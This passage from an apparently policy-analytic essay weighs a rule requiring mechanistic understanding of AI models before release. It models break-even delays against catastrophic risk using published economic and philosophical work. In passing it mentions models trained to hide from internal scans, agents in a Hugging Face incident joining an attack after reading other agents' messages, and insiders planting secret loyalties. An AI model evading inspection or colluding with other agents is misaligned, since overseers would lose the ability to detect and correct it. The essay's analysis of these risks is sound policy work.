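Developments since 2025 somewhat favour this side. Nanda considered reading the chain of thought an easier way to catch misbehaviour, partly because a model at the limit of its ability would probably need to write down its steps. Astra can now solve much harder problems without writing anything. As the alternatives to an internal scan get worse, the scan becomes a more valuable addition to them.

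That does not make the scan more accurate, and Nanda's point about proving an absence still applies. Also, if training teaches a model to hide from the scan, its activations are no longer outside its control. There is a good case for requiring an internal inspection alongside other checks before release, but a much weaker one for keeping a model off the market until an internal inspection is enough on its own.

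### Risks that would remain

Understanding a model does little to stop people misusing it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos. The same explanation of the network would apply to both, and Anthropic could not use it to tell whether a customer asking about a virus was a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Interpretability could still help a little, for example by improving the filters that recognise dangerous requests.

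Understanding would not protect jobs either. A call centre can replace its staff with a model that researchers fully understand as easily as with one they don't. Understanding might speed up job losses, because it would open markets, such as mortgage lending, that are closed to models nobody can explain.

A government or company that used AI to seize power would want a model that reliably followed orders, and better understanding would make such models easier to build. An important exception is a secret loyalty, where an insider trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, because an inspector might find the loyalty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate risk and rates it low.

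Explaining one copy of a model may also not reveal how copies behave when they work together. The agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, and an inspector studying a single copy might never have thought to look for that. In principle, a complete account of the model would include its response to such messages, but a test with planted flaws would cover that response only if the examiner had planted a flaw of that kind.

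### A rough share

The share of catastrophic risk that a requirement removes is roughly

$$m \times c \times d \times f$$

Here *m* is the share of the risk that comes from hidden faults in models, *c* is the part of that share that comes from activities the rule covers, *d* is the fraction of those faults that inspectors find, and *f* is the fraction of the found faults that developers fix. Nobody has measured any of these. Suppose hidden faults account for half the risk, inspectors find 90% of them, and developers fix 80% of those.

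If the rule covers only release, *c* could be small. In its August report, Anthropic judged that misalignment was less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own internal use. The table uses an assumed figure of 30% for released models' share of the risk from hidden faults. Its second row allows for other checks, such as behavioural tests and monitoring, which might have caught 60% of those faults without any delay.

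| Share of catastrophic risk removed | Rule covers release only | Rule also covers all internal use |
|---|---|---|
| If no other check would have worked | 11% | 36% |
| If other checks would have caught 60% of the faults | 4% | 14% |

On these assumptions, raising the inspectors' success rate from 90% to 100% would increase the 36% only to 40%. Extending the rule from release to all internal use would more than triple the share. Legislators could do that without waiting for the science, but it would also stop much more of the industry's work.

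## Weighing the delay against the risk, with numbers

Supporters and critics of an understanding requirement could agree about the state of interpretability and still disagree about waiting, because they start from different estimates of the same few quantities. A simple model can combine those estimates to find the break-even wait, the length of delay at which the expected lives lost by waiting equal the expected lives saved by reducing the risk. Nobody knows the true inputs, so the ones used here are illustrative, and the model is useful mainly for showing how the break-even wait changes with them.

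### A simple model

Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if developers deploy now, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance if they wait. Others may build the technology in the meantime. If the chance of that is *d*, and the risk when they do is *q*, the total risk under the rule is

$$d \times q + (1-d) \times p_1$$

Suppose *p*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 4% and *q* is 15%, because the developers who carry on are less careful. If nobody else builds the technology, the rule cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. If there is a one in five chance that somebody does, it cuts the risk to 6.2%. The benefit disappears when

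$$0.15d + 0.04(1-d) = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{0.06}{0.11} \approx 55\%$$

and above that the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

Waiting also costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, each year of waiting costs 0.375% of the population, and

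$$\text{break-even wait} = \frac{p_0 - [d \times q + (1-d) \times p_1]}{0.00375}$$

This comes to 16 years if *d* is zero and about 10 years if *d* is 20%.

As with lost output, a year's delay loses one year of the full eventual benefit, even though AI would not start preventing half of all deaths on the day of its release. The model leaves out lost income, and including it would shorten the break-even wait. The model also counts the full loss from waiting even if others build the technology safely and share the medicines, and correcting that would lengthen the break-even wait.

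### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the ten-year case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even wait if halved | Break-even wait if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of deploying now | 10% | None, the rule adds risk | 37 years |
| Risk after waiting | 4% | 14 years | Under 2 years |
| Risk if others build it | 15% | 14 years | 2 years |
| Chance that others build it | 20% | 13 years | 4 years |
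| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 50% | 20 years | 5 years |

The break-even wait depends most on the risk of deploying now. The first row somewhat exaggerates this, because someone who puts that risk below 10% would presumably lower the other two risks as well. If all three risks rise and fall together, each percentage point of initial risk justifies about one year of waiting. The break-even wait is then under five months at the superforecasters' 0.38% and about 51 years at 50%. Published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands, so the choice of estimate alone can produce almost any break-even wait.

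The share of deaths that AI would prevent is nearly as uncertain. If it is 1% instead of 50%, the ten-year wait becomes about 500 years.

The worked example also favors the rule by assuming that waiting removes 60% of the risk. The rough estimates for an understanding requirement ranged from 4% to 36%, depending on what the rule covered and how well other checks worked. With *p*<sub>0</sub> and *q* unchanged, those lower percentages justify only much shorter waits.

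| Share of the risk removed | Nobody else builds it | 20% chance that others do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the worked example) | 16 years | 10 years |
| 36% (all internal use covered, no other check works) | 10 years | 5 years |
| 14% (all internal use covered, other checks catch most faults) | 4 years | 4 months |
| 11% (release only, no other check works) | 3 years | None, the rule adds risk |
| 4% (release only, other checks catch most faults) | 1 year | None, the rule adds risk |

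A supporter could answer that a delay also gives people time for other safety work, so *p*<sub>1</sub> might fall further than it would through inspection alone. That is fair, but it supports some kind of pause more than it supports requiring mechanistic understanding.

The chance that others build the technology first also grows with time. If that chance is 5% each year, the break-even wait is about seven years, because the cumulative chance reaches 30% by then.

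The least understood part of this tradeoff may be how quickly waiting lowers the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator promises to keep the risk under about 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. The final model's risk would be 57 times the monthly limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so the company needs at least 17 months. It has 30, but must use some of them for development.

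Gan calculates that the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At a somewhat higher productivity, a company that did its safety research before its development could keep both and bring the 75% down to 8%. Nobody has measured this productivity. Under an understanding requirement, the regulator promises only the standard and lets the date slip, so if the research is slow, the people waiting bear the whole burden.

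### Four published models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two well-known analyses of delay that reach nearly opposite conclusions. The earlier is *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Economists have analyzed the question in terms of growth and investment, in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Main assumptions | Result |
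|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* | Everyone who could ever live | Humanity could spread through space and last for billions of years | Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years |
| Bostrom, *Optimal Timing* | People alive now | Safe superintelligence raises remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 | Deploy at once or wait a few years, unless the risk is very high |
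| Jones | Present and future people, with later years discounted | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and the choice is now or never | Accept a risk of up to 5%, or 29% if AI also halves the death rate |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | A typical household, with later years discounted | A 20% chance that AI leads to a costly disaster, which half of industries using it could not escape | Adopt gradually over about 40 to 60 years |

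None of the four is about a rule like an understanding requirement, and only the last includes learning whether the technology is dangerous. (Bostrom's 2026 paper adds safety tests in a later version.)

### If only people alive today count

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone alive will die without it, on average in about 40 years. If it succeeded, medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If the choice is between deploying now and never deploying, deployment raises life expectancy whenever the risk *x* satisfies

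$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk at which AI would no longer raise average life expectancy, not a level he calls acceptable. It depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure would be 33%.

Most of the paper is about timing. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. By rearranging Bostrom's formula, one finds that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

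$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

People should deploy once the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would offset the gain in safety. If research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, that point comes when the risk is below about 19%. Getting there takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and over nine years from 50%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. People should therefore wait longest when research is moderately productive.

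In the worked example the risk starts at 10%, so under this formula it is best to deploy immediately unless safety research is much faster. This is mainly because Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die in a year, since most are far from old age, so his model overstates the deaths from a short delay more than threefold. With the lower rate, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about five years.

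The results also depend on how people value future years. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that immediate deployment is best if people value all future years equally. If they discount later years by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, immediate deployment is best again.

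Bostrom's more elaborate version separates building the technology from deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first months after researchers can study the finished system, so he would build quickly and pause just before full deployment. For a system that starts with a 20% risk, the best pause ranges from nothing to about 16 months across his eight scenarios. Requiring understanding only before release would put the pause at roughly the stage he favours, but could make it far longer. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

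### Money is a weaker reason to hurry than health

In Jones's simpler model of the tradeoff between economic growth and extinction, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain outweighs it. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so people should never start using the AI.

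As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop running the AI. If the value of extra money falls slowly, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, although Jones finds the implications of the first unappealing in extreme cases.

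In his second model, people take a single gamble and growth rises for good. On the more cautious assumption about money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling people's lifespans, the limit would be 29%, because a longer life makes up for a risk of death much better than extra wealth does.

Jones models a choice between adopting AI and never having it, but notes that delaying adoption until the risk can fall may be better. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

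### Why future people change the answer

Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay would only postpone their better lives. Bostrom's 2003 paper compares the two losses. If ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose at most 1% of the available time. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay that long to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

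Few people would go that far, but even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. Suppose someone counts the loss of all future people as *F* times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, and thinks a delay costs future people nothing. The ten-year break-even wait then becomes

$$10 \times (1+F) \text{ years}$$

The longest justifiable delay doubles if the whole future matters as much as the present generation. If the future matters ten times as much, that delay is 110 years.

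The delay worth accepting is still limited, because other dangers remain while the world waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to deploy is when safety research reduces AI risk, in proportional terms, only as fast as other extinction risks accumulate. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safe AI would remove that danger. The 3.8-percentage-point cut in risk from the worked example would then justify waiting about 38 years, regardless of how many future people one counted. A lower background risk would justify a longer wait, but nobody knows the rate or how much of it AI would remove.

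In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can favour taking the gamble on AI. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This differs from Bostrom's 2003 result mostly because Jones's model treats the choice as now or never, so refusing AI also denies longer lives to every later generation. If AI could be adopted later, those generations would still live longer, and waiting would look much better. A supporter of a pause who appeals to future people therefore needs confidence that the pause will end.

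### The option to deploy later

Officials who wait can still act on what they learn, because a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a release. Economists call the value of this flexibility "option value."

Suppose officials don't know whether a model carries a 1% or a 19% risk, and think the two equally likely. They could find out with two years of research. If the risk is 19%, another ten years would reduce it to 4%. If it is 1%, waiting longer would not lower it. With the earlier death rate, the average losses are as follows.

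| Policy | Average share of people lost |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10% |
| Wait twelve years whatever happens | 7% |
| Study for two years, then choose | 5% |

The twelve-year wait is better than immediate deployment, but being able to end it early saves a further 2% of the population, or more than 150 million people. If officials let the fixed wait run to 20 years, the average loss returns to 10%, the same as with immediate deployment.

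Acemoglu and Lensman build this kind of learning into their model. They assume a 20% chance that the technology will prove disastrous, and that the disaster, if it comes, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one is still to come, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Industries adopt the technology in order of potential harm, from least to most. In their slower-growth case, their formula implies that no industry adopts it for about 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old.

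In this model, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows with its abilities. If most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. But the model also assumes that the disaster is not extinction and that people learn about it just by waiting. If some dangers show up only in use, as ChatGPT's flattery did, people would learn less under a complete ban than the model assumes.

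*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. Its best policy is a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence comes in. The paper shows that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a similar two-stage process, with a trial in a restricted setting followed by a decision to release or withdraw. In both schemes, new evidence can change the decision before anyone fully understands the technology. Under a strict understanding requirement, evidence that a model is safe makes no difference unless it also explains how the model works.

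### When a pause loses its option value

An option is worth little if nobody will ever use it. Let *z* be the chance that a pause becomes permanent, and *L* the loss from never having advanced AI, where 1 means as bad as extinction. If nobody else builds the technology, and leaving aside the yearly deaths, the pause beats deploying now only if

$$z < \frac{p_0 - p_1}{L - p_1}$$

With the risks in the worked example, someone who thinks doing without AI forever would be as bad as extinction should reject the pause if it has more than about a 6% chance of becoming permanent. If they think it would be half as bad, the limit is 13%. For someone who thinks humanity would lose only a tenth of its value without advanced AI, even a pause that was certain to be permanent would be no worse than deploying at a 10% risk. So a 10% chance that a complete account of a model is impossible would be enough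 for the first person to reject the pause, but would be fairly unimportant to the last. (The formula applies when *L* is larger than *p*<sub>1</sub>.)

A pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom warns of a "de facto permaban" and suggests two ways it might happen. People might procrastinate, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. Or each delay might be rational for the people in charge. Most of them at any given time will be neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait a few more years without much personal risk, and so can their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about delay under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion.

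If a rival deploys a comparable system during a pause, officials can still approve their own country's models, but they can no longer decide whether the world takes the risk. An open-ended pause can also lose its value gradually if the researchers move to other work and officials stop looking for evidence that might change their minds.

Bostrom says that rules allowing deployment once a model meets a safety standard might be "theoretically superior to an outright ban", although the standard would be hard to write. A legislature could leave officials more freedom to choose between deployment and delay by requiring them to review the evidence on set dates and letting them approve a model on grounds other than a full explanation of how it works. Releasing models automatically on a fixed date would prevent officials from waiting longer if the evidence was bad.
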